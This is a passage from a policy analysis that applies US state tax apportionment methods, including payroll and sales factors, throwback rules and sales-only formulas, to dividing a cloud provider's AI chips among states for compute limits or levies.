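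The choice matters more for gaming. Suppose one executive who earns $20 million in A moves to an office in C. Separately, suppose the company hires 600 customer support staff in C at $30,000 each. The table shows how many chips each change would add to C's total, assuming everyone already on the payroll earns at least $100,000.

| Labour factor | Executive moves to C | Support staff hired in C |
| --- | --- | --- |
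| Wages | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Headcount | 33 | 11,700 |
| Wages up to $100,000 each | 33 | 4,000 |

Counting wages makes it worthwhile to move a few very well-paid people, who are often the easiest to move because they travel a lot and can plausibly be based in several places. If the formula counts employees instead, it becomes worthwhile to hire many people at low wages or to split one job into two. European proposals for a common formula combine the two measures, which reduces both problems. A cap like Germany's works better in this example because it makes the executive almost irrelevant and still gives a low-paid job less weight than a well-paid one.

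### Payroll as a sign of control

None of these corrections makes payroll a good measure of who directs the machines. Most of a cloud provider's wages go to people who don't operate them, such as salespeople, lawyers and accountants, and there may be few engineers who do.

AI agents, programs that can carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, would further weaken the connection between payroll and control. If they took over so much of the engineering in A that the company halved its payroll there, to $200 million, A's share of the payroll would fall to 66.7%, and its total would fall from 160,000 chips to about 147,000. But the remaining engineers in A would still direct the same machines, with each engineer directing more of them, so the key would register a loss of control that had not occurred.

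Governments could try to correct this by adding the company's spending on agents to its payroll, but they would then have to decide where an agent works. They could use the location of its chips, but the machine factor already counts those. If they instead use the location of the person instructing the agent, they might as well look for that person directly.

The fourth test in the American rules uses the place from which the company exercises its power to direct an employee's work. For machines, the equivalent would be the workplace of the people who can start them, stop them or give them to another customer. Operators need to know who has this access for their own security, so records should exist. A company could still give the passwords to someone in a convenient state, so officials would have to check who actually used them.

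For a limit on compute, governments would do better to check access than to count wages. If they use payroll to divide a levy, a sensible formula would cap the wages counted, assign them to the place of work, and include leased staff.

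## Measuring the sales factor

User state C has a tenth of the hypothetical provider's machines, but the equal-weight key attributes 31% of the compute to it, mostly because of the sales factor. The key allocates 100,000 of the provider's 300,000 chips in proportion to sales, so each percentage point of a state's share of sales adds 1,000 chips to its total.

Delpeuch and colleagues argue that sales are harder to manipulate than payroll or assets because companies can't easily relocate their final customers. They add that company accounts do not yet record customers' locations consistently, especially for digital services. A company may still be able to change the state in which its sales count without moving its customers.

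### Where a sale takes place

Sales of goods are relatively easy to assign to a state. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *2026 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) explains that every US state with a corporate income tax counts a sale of goods where the goods end up. If the provider built a server in A and delivered it to a buyer in C, the sale would count in C.

The drafters of the 1957 model act treated services differently, counting a sale in the state where the seller does the work. If the work takes place in several states, the whole sale counts in the state with the largest share of the cost, a method known as *cost of performance*. This compromise kept the paperwork simple at a time when remote services were a small part of the economy.

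Most states have since switched to *market-based sourcing*, which counts the sale of a service in the state where the customer benefits from it. Virginia's tax department found 12 states using it in 2010, 37 in 2020 and 41 of 48 jurisdictions by January 2025. Virginia itself still used the older rule in early 2026, and *The Laboratories of Democracy at Work* (Hamer and White, 2026) lists a bill to change it as introduced but not enacted.

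Suppose a manufacturer in C pays the cloud provider $10 million for a year of chip time. Its staff in C use 70% of that chip time, and its design office in A uses the rest.

| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's costs for the contract | $3.5 million | $4.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Sale by cost of performance | 0 | $10 million | 0 |
| Sale by customer benefit | $3 million | 0 | $7 million |

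Under the older rule, a small shift in costs can change which state all the receipts count in. If the provider moved $300,000 of maintenance work from B to A, A would have the largest share of the cost and the entire $10 million would count there.

The Virginia tax department also objects that the cost rule often duplicates the property and payroll factors. If B had the largest cost in each of the provider's contracts, its share of sales would be 100% instead of 5%. The equal-weight key would then attribute 142,000 chips to B instead of 47,000, and 28,000 to C instead of 93,000. Customers would have almost no effect on the key.

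Market-based sourcing needs more information, and states have disagreed about what "market" means. Alabama's rules, reprinted in the Multistate Tax Commission's *State Market Sourcing Rules* (2014), used the billing address for most services to individuals. For services to businesses, the method depended on whether the service had a substantial connection to a particular place. A firm that trained a customer's employees in four states split its fee among those states in proportion to the hours of training in each. An accountant who prepared the tax return of a company with offices in five states assigned the whole fee to the state where the company had its principal place of business.

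Officials could treat chip time like either training or accountancy. The training rule would count 70% of the manufacturer's contract in C and 30% in A, while the accountancy rule would count all of it in C. The training rule is fairer if the provider can see which office used the machines, but the accountancy rule requires only one address.

When a company could not determine the location, Alabama told it to make a reasonable approximation. Population is one possible basis, but according to Pillsbury's *Sourced and Settled*, California limits which foreign populations a company can include for tax years from 2026. Population would be a poor guide to AI compute because one laboratory can use more chip time than a million chatbot users.

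### Sales into states that cannot tax the seller

A sale can count in a state that has no power to tax the seller, perhaps because the company has too little connection with it. If no other state claims the sale, part of the profit goes untaxed and is called nowhere income. States have two remedies. Under a *throwback* rule, the state the goods came from adds the sale to its own sales. Under a *throwout* rule, a state removes the sale from the company's total sales.

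If a state has sales of *s*, the company's total sales are *T*, and *n* of that total went to states that cannot tax it, the state's sales factor is:

- with neither rule: **s ÷ T**
- with throwback, for the state of origin: **(s + n) ÷ T**
- with throwout: **s ÷ (T − n)**

The cloud provider makes 30% of its sales in A, 5% in B and 65% in C. Suppose C cannot tax the provider and A counts as the origin of the sales to C.

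| | Home state A | Host state B | Nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Throwback | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Throwout | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

Fritts, an analyst at the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, says that throwback raises a company's tax more aggressively than throwout. This is true for A, but B gains only from throwout. The two states therefore have reason to prefer different rules, and if each used the rule that gave it more, their shares would total 109.3%.

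California's throwback rule covers only goods, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, while Alabama's throwout rule covered services. The Tax Foundation opposes both rules. Johns (*Throwback and Throwout Rules by State, 2024*, 2024) argues that throwback discourages investment. A company can avoid throwback by shipping from a state without such a rule, so it has a reason to put its warehouse there.

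For compute, these rules would mainly be used for customers in countries that had not joined the agreement. Delpeuch and colleagues think similar rules could work between countries, depending on political agreement and the capacity to enforce them. Throwback would require defining where a cloud service comes from, and the best candidate is the location of the machines that did the work. That would also be the right result for a limit meant to guard against seizure. Throwout would attribute the chips to A and B according to how many other customers each had, which has no bearing on who controls the chips. Throwout is probably good enough for a levy, and it needs no record of which machines served which customers.

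Neither rule would deal with C's machines and payroll, which would leave another 28,000 chips unattributed unless the other two factors had similar rules.

### Microsoft's short-term securities

A company can also reduce a state's share by inflating its total sales. In 1991 Microsoft invested its spare cash in short-term securities, such as Treasury bills, through a treasury department in Washington State. About 80% of its investment receipts came from securities it had held for 30 days or less. When a bill that had cost $99 paid out $100, Microsoft treated the full $100 as a sale outside California. The Supreme Court of California's *Microsoft Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (2006) gives the totals:

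| | Receipts | Income | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term securities | $5.7 billion | $10.7 million | under 0.2% |
| Rest of the business | $2.1 billion | $659 million | over 31% |

Microsoft's securities produced about 73% of its receipts but just under 2% of its income. Including those receipts would have cut California's sales factor from roughly 11% to 3%. California averaged three factors at the time, so the change would have reduced Microsoft's tax in the state by nearly half.

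The court agreed with Microsoft that the statutory term "gross receipts" included the whole redemption price. Microsoft still lost, because the model act lets officials depart from the formula when it does not fairly represent a company's business in the state. Officials must prove this by clear and convincing evidence and propose a reasonable alternative.

The court's explanation applies to any sales factor. In effect, the formula multiplies a company's sales in a state by its average margin everywhere, so it works only if margins are reasonably similar. With the securities included, Microsoft's average margin was 8.6%, so the formula treated a dollar of software sales in California as if it had earned 8.6 cents. The business apart from the securities earned over 31 cents per dollar of sales.

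Microsoft could have increased its redemptions further by buying securities with shorter maturities. If a company keeps $100 million in 28-day bills and reinvests it whenever they mature, it collects about $1.3 billion a year in redemptions. With seven-day securities, it would collect about $5.2 billion. The court warned that companies could use this method to reduce their state tax to almost nothing.

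California's tax authority proposed counting only the gain on each redemption, and the court accepted this for Microsoft but warned that the method could overcorrect. Suppose a company earns $1 on a $10 sale in state X and $1 on a $10,000 sale in state Y. If officials count full receipts in both states, Y's sale counts for 1,000 times as much as X's. If they count only the $1 gain in Y but the full $10 in X, X's sale counts for ten times as much as Y's.

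The state legislature later adopted a general rule through a 2009 amendment that applies to tax years from 2011, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The text, published by FindLaw, excludes from gross receipts both repaid principal and money from investments that a company holds to manage its cash. A broker whose main business is trading securities still counts its receipts from trades.

### Matching the factor to the base

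Microsoft and California later had a similar dispute over dividends. In the year to June 2018, Microsoft received dividends from foreign affiliates outside its water's-edge group and deducted 75% of them from its taxable income. It claimed a refund of $93.9 million, arguing that the deducted dividends should still count in its total sales. The California Office of Tax Appeals' *Appeal of Microsoft Corporation and Subsidiaries* (2024) records that the office had agreed in 2023 and added $108.8 billion to the denominator. Ford reports that in June 2024 the governor signed a law overturning the decision.

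The tax authority had argued that receipts should stay out of the formula if the income from them is not in the base. The appeals office found no such principle in the statute, but it is a good one for a new formula. Without it, a company can use untaxed receipts to reduce the share of its income apportioned to every state where it has customers.

California has also faced the opposite accusation. Its rules let officials leave a large one-off sale out of the sales total while still counting the profit as income to be divided. Wilford (2025), in *California Faces Lawsuits Over Tax Apportionment Rules*, imagines an Oregon business that has $50,000 of ordinary sales in each of the two states and sells an Oregon factory for $900,000. Oregon counts the factory sale and claims 95% of the income. California leaves it out and claims 50%, so together they tax 145% of the income. The arithmetic is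 correct, though Wilford works for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, whose sister organisation is suing California over the 2024 law.

Florida challenged these rules directly in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Florida v. California and Franchise Tax Board of California* (2025). On 1 June 2026 the Court refused to hear the case, so it did not decide whether the rules were lawful. Under a compute agreement, any exclusion should apply in every state at once, and no single government should have the discretion to make one.

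### Revenue, tokens or chip-hours

Tax authorities measure sales in money. For compute, governments could instead count *tokens*, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, or the chip-hours each customer used. No tax authority appears to have tried either measure, so the case for them is inferred from experience with revenue.

Suppose customers in A send 10 trillion tokens a year through a large model, and customers in C send 90 trillion through a small one. A million tokens cost $10 and take one chip-hour on the large model, but cost $1 and take 0.05 chip-hours on the small one.

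| | Home state A | User state C | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 90 trillion | 10% |
| Revenue | $100 million | $90 million | 53% |
| Chip-hours | 10 million | 4.5 million | 69% |

Revenue has the best records, because auditors already check it, and it suits a levy on what customers pay. But it depends on discounts and exchange rates, and it misses free use. A free chatbot's users can occupy thousands of chips without adding any sales revenue in their state. If advertisers pay for the chatbot, the revenue may count in the advertisers' state. Delpeuch and colleagues similarly argue that sales of digital services in general may not capture the value of users' activity and data.

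Counting tokens includes free use, but it gives a token from a tiny model the same weight as one from the largest. It also leaves out customers who rent chips to run their own software. Chip-hours, weighted by performance, cover all of these cases and are closest to the base. Customers who pay by the hour have bills that can be compared with the operator's records, but free users do not.

Training runs complicate all three measures, because a model in training has no customers yet. Suppose 60% of the provider's chip-hours go to training runs by its own engineers in A, and the other 40% serve customers in the usual proportions. Governments could leave training out of the factor, or treat the engineers as the users.

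| Chips attributed to | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training left out | 160,000 | 47,000 | 93,000 |
| Training counted in A | 202,000 | 44,000 | 54,000 |

If the formula is used to set a limit on compute, it seems right to count the engineers as users, since they decide what to train and have the model when the run ends. But it would be odd for a levy on cloud sales to count work that nobody has bought. Governments could instead wait to see where the model's customers are. That would be fairer in theory, but they would have to revise their figures years later, and some models never reach the market.

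### Customers who are hard to place

A customer can be a multinational too. A bank might have its headquarters in A, programmers in C who use the service, and account holders in B who benefit from it. Each state could claim the whole contract under some version of market-based sourcing. Headquarters are easy to check, and US export controls use them, but assigning use by headquarters would concentrate it in a few rich states. The programmers' workplace is a better measure of who is using the machines. That measure fails when the bank's software calls the AI model automatically, so the formula would need a fallback for those cases, probably headquarters.

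Other customers hide where they are. A user in C can connect through a server in A, so the provider sees a network address in A. Billing addresses and bank details are harder to fake, although a shell company can supply both. Delpeuch and colleagues suggest that experience with value added tax offers a credible basis for locating customers. Officials could require two independent records that agree, such as a bank account and a network address.

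A few disguised customers would hardly matter for a levy but would matter much more for a limit, because the users who hide may be the ones the limit is meant to cover. Full identity checks on every customer would be intrusive and expensive, so governments might reserve them for large users. A threshold of one million chip-hours a year, for example, would cover anyone using the equivalent of about 114 chips around the clock. Customers could split their use among several accounts to stay below the threshold, so the provider would need to combine the use of accounts with a common owner.

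### Selling through intermediaries

Suppose a reseller in B buys chip time worth 30% of the provider's sales and resells it to customers in C. If the formula counts sales where the first buyer is located, B's share of sales rises from 5% to 35% and C's falls from 65% to 35%. The formula then attributes 30,000 of C's chips to B. An ordinary reseller would cause this shift unintentionally, but a company could also set one up to help C stay under a limit.

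Tax law's remedy is to *look through* the buyer to the people behind it. Moll (2026), in *California Market-based Sourcing Rules To Impact Asset Managers*, reports that California may now tax a fund manager's fees according to where the fund's investors live, since the investors benefit even though the fund pays the fee.

A look-through rule for compute would count chip-hours where the reseller's customers are. But the provider does not know who those customers are, and the reseller will not want to give its customer list to a supplier that may also be a competitor. Resellers could report directly to officials, giving only the chip-hours for each state. That adds a reporting duty for companies that own no chips, some of which will be in countries outside the agreement. If a reseller refuses to report, the key could count its chip-hours in the state where the machines are. This would at least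 prevent the provider from choosing a convenient state for the reseller.

### Padding the total

The equivalent of Microsoft's securities would be a very large volume of output that takes little computing to produce. Suppose the key measures sales in tokens, and the provider serves 10 quadrillion tokens a year using a billion chip-hours. Customers in C account for 65% of both the tokens and the chip-hours. The provider then gives a friendly company in B free use of a tiny model, which produces another 10 quadrillion tokens of automatic text at 0.01 chip-hours per million tokens.

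The extra work takes 100 million chip-hours, or about 11,400 chips running all year, which is less than 4% of the provider's fleet. But it doubles the number of tokens, so C's share falls from 65% to 32.5% and its count drops by 32,500 chips. If the key measured chip-hours instead, C's share would fall only to 59.1% and its count would drop by about 5,900 chips. Revenue would not change, because the company in B pays nothing.

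Counting chip-hours thus prevents most of the padding, but it relies on the operator's records. Officials could go further and exclude work with no real purpose, but they would have to judge what customers do with their machines. A narrower rule would exclude free or heavily discounted capacity for a single business customer above some size. It would exclude the company in B while still counting ordinary free chatbot users. It would also exclude some genuine gifts, for instance to universities, and governments would have to decide whether to exempt them.

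### Choosing who signs the contract

A multinational customer can often choose which of its subsidiaries signs a contract. If the manufacturer in C had its subsidiary in B sign for the $10 million of chip time, a rule based on billing addresses would count the sale in B, even though nobody there used the machines. The rule should instead count sales where the service is used. This requires the provider to keep records of which offices used it, so a simpler rule for small contracts would be sensible.

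The provider can also choose which affiliate makes the sale. If officials examine each affiliate separately, the provider can sell to customers in C through one that C has no power to tax. Many US states now examine the whole group instead. California, for example, checks whether any member of the group is taxable in the state where the goods arrive. Tax lawyers call this the *Finnigan* rule, after a California case, and call the older, separate examination the *Joyce* rule. Hamer and White count 17 states that had already adopted *Finnigan* and report that New Jersey, Illinois and Washington, D.C., recently joined them.

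The rule is harder to apply to a distant seller than to write. Virginia's tax department estimates that the bill to adopt market-based sourcing would cost the state $29.1 million in its 2028 budget year and would not raise revenue until 2030, because some out-of-state companies that would owe more tax might not file at first. The department calls the estimate speculative because it has no data on companies that have never filed in Virginia. User states in a compute agreement would face the same delay, and would depend on the home or host state to make the provider report.

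## Setting the weights, and why US states moved to sales alone

Once governments have defined the factors, they have to decide how much each one counts. In 1978 almost every US state with a corporate income tax gave property, payroll and sales equal weight. Today most states count only sales. They changed their formulas one at a time, without being told to by Congress. Governments that could choose their own compute keys would face some of the same temptations.

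### The Iowa formula

Moorman Manufacturing made animal feed in Illinois. About 20% of its sales were in Iowa, where it had six warehouses and more than 500 salesmen. Iowa had divided profits by sales alone since 1934. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. Bair* (1978), this formula gave Iowa 21.9% of the company's profit for the year to March 1968, while equal weights would have given it 14.1%. The company's Iowa tax was therefore $121,363 instead of $81,466.

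Moorman objected that Iowa was taxing profit earned in Illinois, and that from 1970 Illinois, which used three factors, was taxing some of the same profit. The Court rejected both arguments. The company had no accounts separating what it earned from making feed from what it earned from selling it, so the Court could not rule out that the Illinois factory had barely made money. Either state could have ended the overlap by adopting the other's formula, and the Constitution did not specify which one should. The majority left uniform rules to Congress, because choosing one meant weighing the interests of every state.

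In his dissent, Justice Powell gave an example of two companies that each earn $1 million. One produces everything in Iowa and the other in Illinois, and both make half their sales in each state. Both states tax profit at 5%.

| | Iowa company pays | Illinois company pays | Each state collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states use the same formula | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Iowa counts only sales, Illinois counts three factors | $33,333 | $66,667 | $50,000 |

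Neither state's revenue changes, but the Iowa company now pays half as much as its competitor. Powell compared Iowa's formula to a tariff on goods from other states combined with a subsidy for Iowa's own exporters. Justice Blackmun, also dissenting, predicted that other states would see the same advantage and copy the formula.

Later, in the packaging company's 1983 case, the Court named two tests that a formula must pass. In the Tax Foundation's summary, *external consistency* requires the tax to bear some rational relationship to what the company does in the state, and *internal consistency* requires that the states together would tax no more than 100% of the company's income if they all used the same formula.

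Iowa's formula passes the second test because a company's shares of sales add up to 100%. But the test assumes that every state uses the same formula, and in Powell's example the two states use different ones. Although each state's formula passes, together they tax the Illinois company on 133% of its profit.

Florida's recent lawsuit against California came close to reopening the question. The complaint concerned one-off sales, but Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should Single-Sales-Factor Formulas Be Constitutional?*, reads into it a claim that sales-only formulas are unconstitutional, and thinks the complaint unjustified. The Supreme Court refused the case in June, so the 1978 ruling stands. Two justices dissented, but Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Stays Out of Florida's Tax Dispute With California* (2026) reports that they did so because they thought the Court had no discretion to turn such cases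 away, not because they agreed with Florida.

### From equal weights to sales alone

The equal weights were a bargain between states that mainly produce goods and states that mainly buy them. William Pierce, the main drafter of the 1957 model act, said that it "represents a compromise between the positions of consumer and manufacturing states" (quoted in McLure and Hellerstein, 2002, *Does Sales-Only Apportionment of Corporate Income Violate International Trade Rules?*).

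Many states first gave sales double weight:

**share = (share of property + share of payroll + 2 × share of sales) ÷ 4**

Jaros (2025), in *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues*, counts 25 states that moved to sales alone, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2002 almost three-quarters of the states with a corporate income tax gave sales at least half the weight, including eight that used only sales. Twenty states then belonged to the Multistate Tax Compact, an agreement meant to promote uniform rules, and most of them had abandoned its equal-weight formula.

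Six states moved to sales alone in 2007. The Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Apportionment of Corporate Income* (2022) lists Idaho, Montana, New Hampshire and Vermont with double-weighted sales and Tennessee with triple-weighted sales. All five now count only sales. For 2026, the Tax Foundation lists 38 jurisdictions that count only sales and two, Florida and Virginia, that give sales half the weight. Alaska, Hawaii, Kansas, New Mexico, North Dakota and Oklahoma still use equal weights.

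California's Legislative Analyst's Office counts 34 sales-only states, while the Tax Foundation counts 38. The Tax Foundation includes the District of Columbia, which is not a state, and Texas, which taxes gross receipts instead of profit. Without them its count is 36. The other two are probably Arizona and Massachusetts, since the 2022 table lists two formulas for each and the California office counts only states that primarily use sales alone. The California office also gives a figure of 38, but for all states that weight sales more than the other factors, including those that use sales alone.

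The same drift would change the division of the hypothetical cloud provider's 300,000 chips as follows. The last column shows how many chips the key assigns to a state other than the one where they are located.

| Key | Home state A | Host state B | User state C | Chips attributed elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Territorial count | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal weights | 53.3% | 15.7% | 31.0% | 73,000 |
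| Sales double-weighted | 47.5% | 13.0% | 39.5% | 88,500 |
| Sales alone | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 165,000 |

B has 120,000 chips on its territory throughout, but its attributed total falls from 47,000 to 39,000 and then to 15,000. If the purpose is to know where the company's chips are, a sales-only formula would assign more than half of them to the wrong place.

Raising the weight on sales also lets companies shift more chips by manipulating the sales factor. The reseller in the previous section, which shifted 30,000 chips from C to B under equal weights, would shift 90,000 under sales alone.

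### A weight on payroll taxes hiring

Germany's wage key partly turns a tax on profit into a tax on wages, and the other factors work the same way. Wilson and Gordon (1986), in *An Examination of Multijurisdictional Corporate Income Taxation under Formula Apportionment*, describe the three-factor formula as, in effect, three separate taxes. McLure and Hellerstein compare them to taxes on payroll, on property, and on sales where the goods arrive.

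Suppose the cloud provider earns $1 billion a year and pays $500 million in wages, and B taxes its share of the profit at 6%. The table shows how much more tax the company would owe B each year after three different moves, if its total profit stayed the same.

| Move to B | Equal weights | Sales double-weighted | Sales alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million of payroll | $0.4 million | $0.3 million | 0 |
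| 30,000 chips | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | 0 |
| Customers who make up 10% of sales | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for Germany's wage key, except that it uses B's tax rate and multiplies by the factor's weight. With equal weights, each dollar of payroll moved to B adds 4 cents (6% × ⅓ × 2) to the tax owed there.

If A taxes profit at the same rate with the same formula, moving the 30,000 chips to B saves the company $2 million in A and costs it $2 million more in B, so its total tax does not change. But if B alone stops counting machines, the company still saves the $2 million in A and pays nothing extra in B. This makes B $2 million a year more attractive, partly at A's expense. A can remove the advantage by dropping the machine weight too.

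Exporters gain the most from such a change. McLure and Hellerstein imagine a manufacturer with all its property and payroll in one state and all its customers elsewhere. Its home state taxes two-thirds of its profit under equal weights, half if sales count double, and none under sales alone. If the same manufacturer sold everything at home, the state would tax all of its profit under any of the three formulas.

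McLure and Hellerstein suspect that this makes a sales-only formula an illegal export subsidy under international trade rules. They present this as a prima facie case and acknowledge one possible defence, that the formula favours sales to other US states as much as sales abroad. Their argument covers goods. It might not apply to cloud providers, because the United States reserved the right to keep its states' apportionment methods for services when it signed the 1994 trade agreements.

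### How legislatures were persuaded

Companies that stood to gain from a sales-only formula pressed states to adopt it. Massachusetts did so after Raytheon threatened to cut jobs in the state, according to the research institute ITEP. *The "Single Sales Factor" Formula for State Corporate Taxes* (Mazerov 2005) describes aggressive lobbying by business representatives in several states. In New York, The Business Council, a business association, publicised an estimate that the change would bring more than 160,000 jobs (*Single-sales factor helps states in jobs race, studies find*).

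California's voters also had a revenue reason for the change. Until 2013, companies in the state could use whichever formula gave them the lower tax. Proposition 39 made sales alone compulsory for most of them, and the Legislative Analyst's Office notes that it was expected to raise revenue partly because it ended this choice. The office also says that if California had kept taxing payroll and property while other states stopped, companies with large operations in California would have been at a disadvantage.

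The change does take one bargaining tool away from companies. MassBudget's *Due to Single Sales Factor Apportionment, Multinational Corporations Cannot Dodge State Taxes* (2025) argues that a company can no longer cut its Massachusetts tax on profits by moving staff or operations out of the state, because only its sales there count.

States whose industries can't leave have had less reason to switch to a sales-only formula. Jaros found that states collecting more tax on oil, gas and mineral extraction were less likely to adopt one. Alaska, New Mexico, North Dakota and Oklahoma, four of the six states that still use equal weights, are large oil or gas producers. A company can't move an oil field to a state with a better formula. Factories also stay in place once built, but companies choose where to build them, so states can compete for them. In an appendix, Jaros reports that states with more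 manufacturing jobs were more likely to switch.

Data centres are more like factories in this respect, and Virginia has written a formula to attract them. Its ordinary formula, in the Code of Virginia's *What income apportioned and how*, gives sales double weight. The Code of Virginia's *Apportionment; taxpayers with enterprise data center operations* replaces this with sales alone for companies that agree with the state's economic development authority to invest at least $150 million in a new data centre. The company must own the data centre, and the company or its affiliates must run it substantially for their own use. The sales-only formula applies once the authority certifies that the investment is complete.

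The statute's stated reason is that states often compete for good data centres. If B were Virginia and the hypothetical company qualified, the share of its profit taxable there would fall from 13% to 5%. Some companies that also meet separate investment and job thresholds can subtract their Virginia sales for seven years, which would reduce the share to zero.

This does not seem to have had much effect at first. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia business and corporate tax for AI data center companies* cites a 2019 state study that found no such data centre had yet switched to the formula. Companies that rent out space do not qualify for it. The state also exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, which was reportedly worth $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, so operators had another and probably much larger reason to build there.

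### Did the states gain jobs?

The best-known evidence for the move toward sales comes from Goolsbee and Maydew (2000), in *Coveting thy neighbor's manufacturing*. They compared states from 1978 to 1994, as some cut the payroll weight and others did not. Cutting that weight from one third to one quarter, as double-weighting sales does, raised manufacturing employment by about 1.1% in the average state. In a state with 400,000 factory workers, that would be 4,400 jobs. The effect was larger in the long run and came mostly from makers of durable goods.

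But nationwide, the effect was close to zero. In an earlier working paper, Goolsbee and Maydew put the gain at about 3% and wrote that every job a state gained this way came from another state. They concluded that a formula set by the federal government would be better for the country. In the first version of their paper, Gordon and Wilson had called formula apportionment politically "very unstable".

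The jobs result has not held up well. Merriman (2015), in *A Replication of “Coveting Thy Neighbor’s Manufacturing”*, re-collected the data and reproduced the headline figure, but found that it depended on fairly arbitrary choices about which observations to include. Goolsbee and Maydew also ran a version of the test that Merriman considers better, and it showed no statistically significant effect. When Merriman allowed for correlation between a state's observations in successive years, as economists now usually do, cutting the payroll weight had no significant effect on manufacturing jobs. Newer data gave the result only weak support.

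Clausing's *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment* (2016) covered a later period, 1986 to 2012, and examined investment and sales as well as jobs. With adequate controls, none of the three responded to the states' choices on corporate tax. In an earlier report, Clausing had found little sensitivity "especially in recent years". Tax revenue did respond to those choices.

These studies do not rule out small effects, or larger ones in particular industries. Jaros mentions Swenson's study of companies in five states, which found that sales-only formulas raised employment at local companies and reduced it at companies from elsewhere. A study of total employment could miss these changes. None of the research isolates data centres, which employ few people and have grown enormously since 2012. Still, the research gives legislators much less reason to expect new jobs from a sales-only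 formula than they had in 2000.

### Did they lose revenue?

In theory, a state that switches to sales alone gains taxable profit if its share of a company's sales is larger than the average of its shares of property and payroll, and loses taxable profit if it is smaller. Jaros calls the first kind of state market-intensive and the second production-intensive. For the cloud provider, A and B are production-intensive and C is market-intensive. Once states like C switch, however, A and B have reason to follow, because they may otherwise lose the machines and the staff as well. Jaros cites earlier work that modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does.

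Jaros estimated each state's taxable profit by dividing its corporate tax revenue by its tax rate. On average, this estimate rose by 3.6% in the year a state switched, and by 7.1% between the year before the switch and the year after. Jaros had no comparison group, so the rise may reflect the economy more than the formula.

Jaros then compared the six states that switched in 2007 with nine that switched between 2015 and 2018, using data up to 2014. Relative to the later group, taxable profit in the six states was 29% lower after the switch. The difference was not statistically significant once Jaros allowed for correlation between observations from the same state.

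The 29% also exaggerates the effect of the switch. Jaros's year-by-year estimates show that taxable profit in the six states was already falling relative to the others from about 2002, well before they changed their formulas. Compared with 2006 alone, their taxable profit was only about 6% lower on average from 2007 to 2014, and the difference was not significant in any of those years.

In a third test, Jaros compared each of 26 states with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the switch. Taxable profit fell by an average of 4.4% in the first three years and 8.9% over the longer run. Most estimates for individual states were again too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although Michigan, Indiana and Delaware had significant long-run losses.

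Jaros thinks companies may have learned to sell into states that could not tax them. A 1959 federal law prevents a state from taxing a company's profit on goods if the company only solicits orders there. When the formula counts only sales, a company gains more from keeping its staff and property out of the states where it sells. Jaros's explanation is plausible, but the data do not show it directly. The 1959 law would not protect a cloud provider, because it covers only goods.

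Together, the studies suggest that the states changed their formulas for modest and uncertain benefits. They kept doing so because the fear of losing a factory to another state is enough for a legislature to lower a weight, even without proof that doing so will attract one.

### When every state picks its own compute key

The states' formulas have mostly converged, which reduces the overlap that Moorman complained about. Compute keys might not converge, because under a limit each state would want the smallest possible total.

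Since a key is a weighted average, a state's share lies between its smallest factor and its largest. A state will therefore put all the weight on its smallest factor if it wants the lowest possible share, or on its largest if it wants the highest.

| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Payroll | 80% | 2% | 18% | 100% |
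| Sales | 30% | 5% | 65% | 100% |
| **Each picks its smallest factor** | 30% (sales) | 2% (payroll) | 10% (machines) | **42%** |
| **Each picks its largest factor** | 80% (payroll) | 40% (machines) | 65% (sales) | **185%** |

In the first case, A reports 90,000 chips, B 6,000 and C 30,000. Together they count 126,000 of the company's 300,000 chips and leave 174,000 unattributed. If each state has a limit of 100,000, all three comply, although A has 150,000 chips on its territory and B has 120,000.

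If every state picks its smallest factor, the total can't exceed 100%, because no state's smallest factor is larger than its share of sales, and the shares of sales add up to 100%. The total reaches 100% only if each state's share is the same for all three factors. In that case no formula is needed, because every key gives the same result.

A single state can leave many chips uncounted by changing its weights. If A and B keep equal weights and C puts all its weight on machines, C's share falls from 31% to 10%, and 63,000 chips go uncounted.

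When states claim benefits, the problem is double counting. With a levy of $30 million, each state's largest factor would entitle A to $24 million, B to $12 million and C to $19.5 million, or $55.5 million in all. If each state collected its share directly, the company would pay the full $55.5 million. If the states were sharing a fixed fund, they would have to scale their claims down to $13.0 million for A, $6.5 million for B and $10.5 million for C.

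Scaling corrects the total, but states still gain by inflating their claims. If A used equal weights while the others kept their largest factors, A would receive only $10.1 million.

### Testing the total as well as the key

The American tests would not catch most of this. Keys that count only payroll, only machines or only sales would each be internally consistent, so officials who checked them one at a time would approve all three, even though together they produce the 185% in the table. The internal consistency test would catch a rule that let a state use its largest factor, because the shares would total more than 100% if every state adopted it.

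A rule that let every state use its smallest factor would pass the consistency test, which only rules out totals above 100%. A limit on compute therefore also needs the opposite test, which checks whether the states would attribute at least 100% of the chips if they all used the rule. Officials should also add up the chips that states actually attributed each year and compare the total with the company's inventory, because the consistency tests do not cover cases where states use different keys.

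Such a check matters more for compute limits than for tax, because a company has little reason to complain about an undercount. Moorman sued because two states were taxing it too much. The Iowa company in Powell's example paid tax on only 67% of its profit under the same mixture of formulas, so it would have had no reason to sue. Under a limit, an undercount can suit the company and all the states that host, run or use its machines. The states that lose have no part in the company's business and may not have access to its figures.

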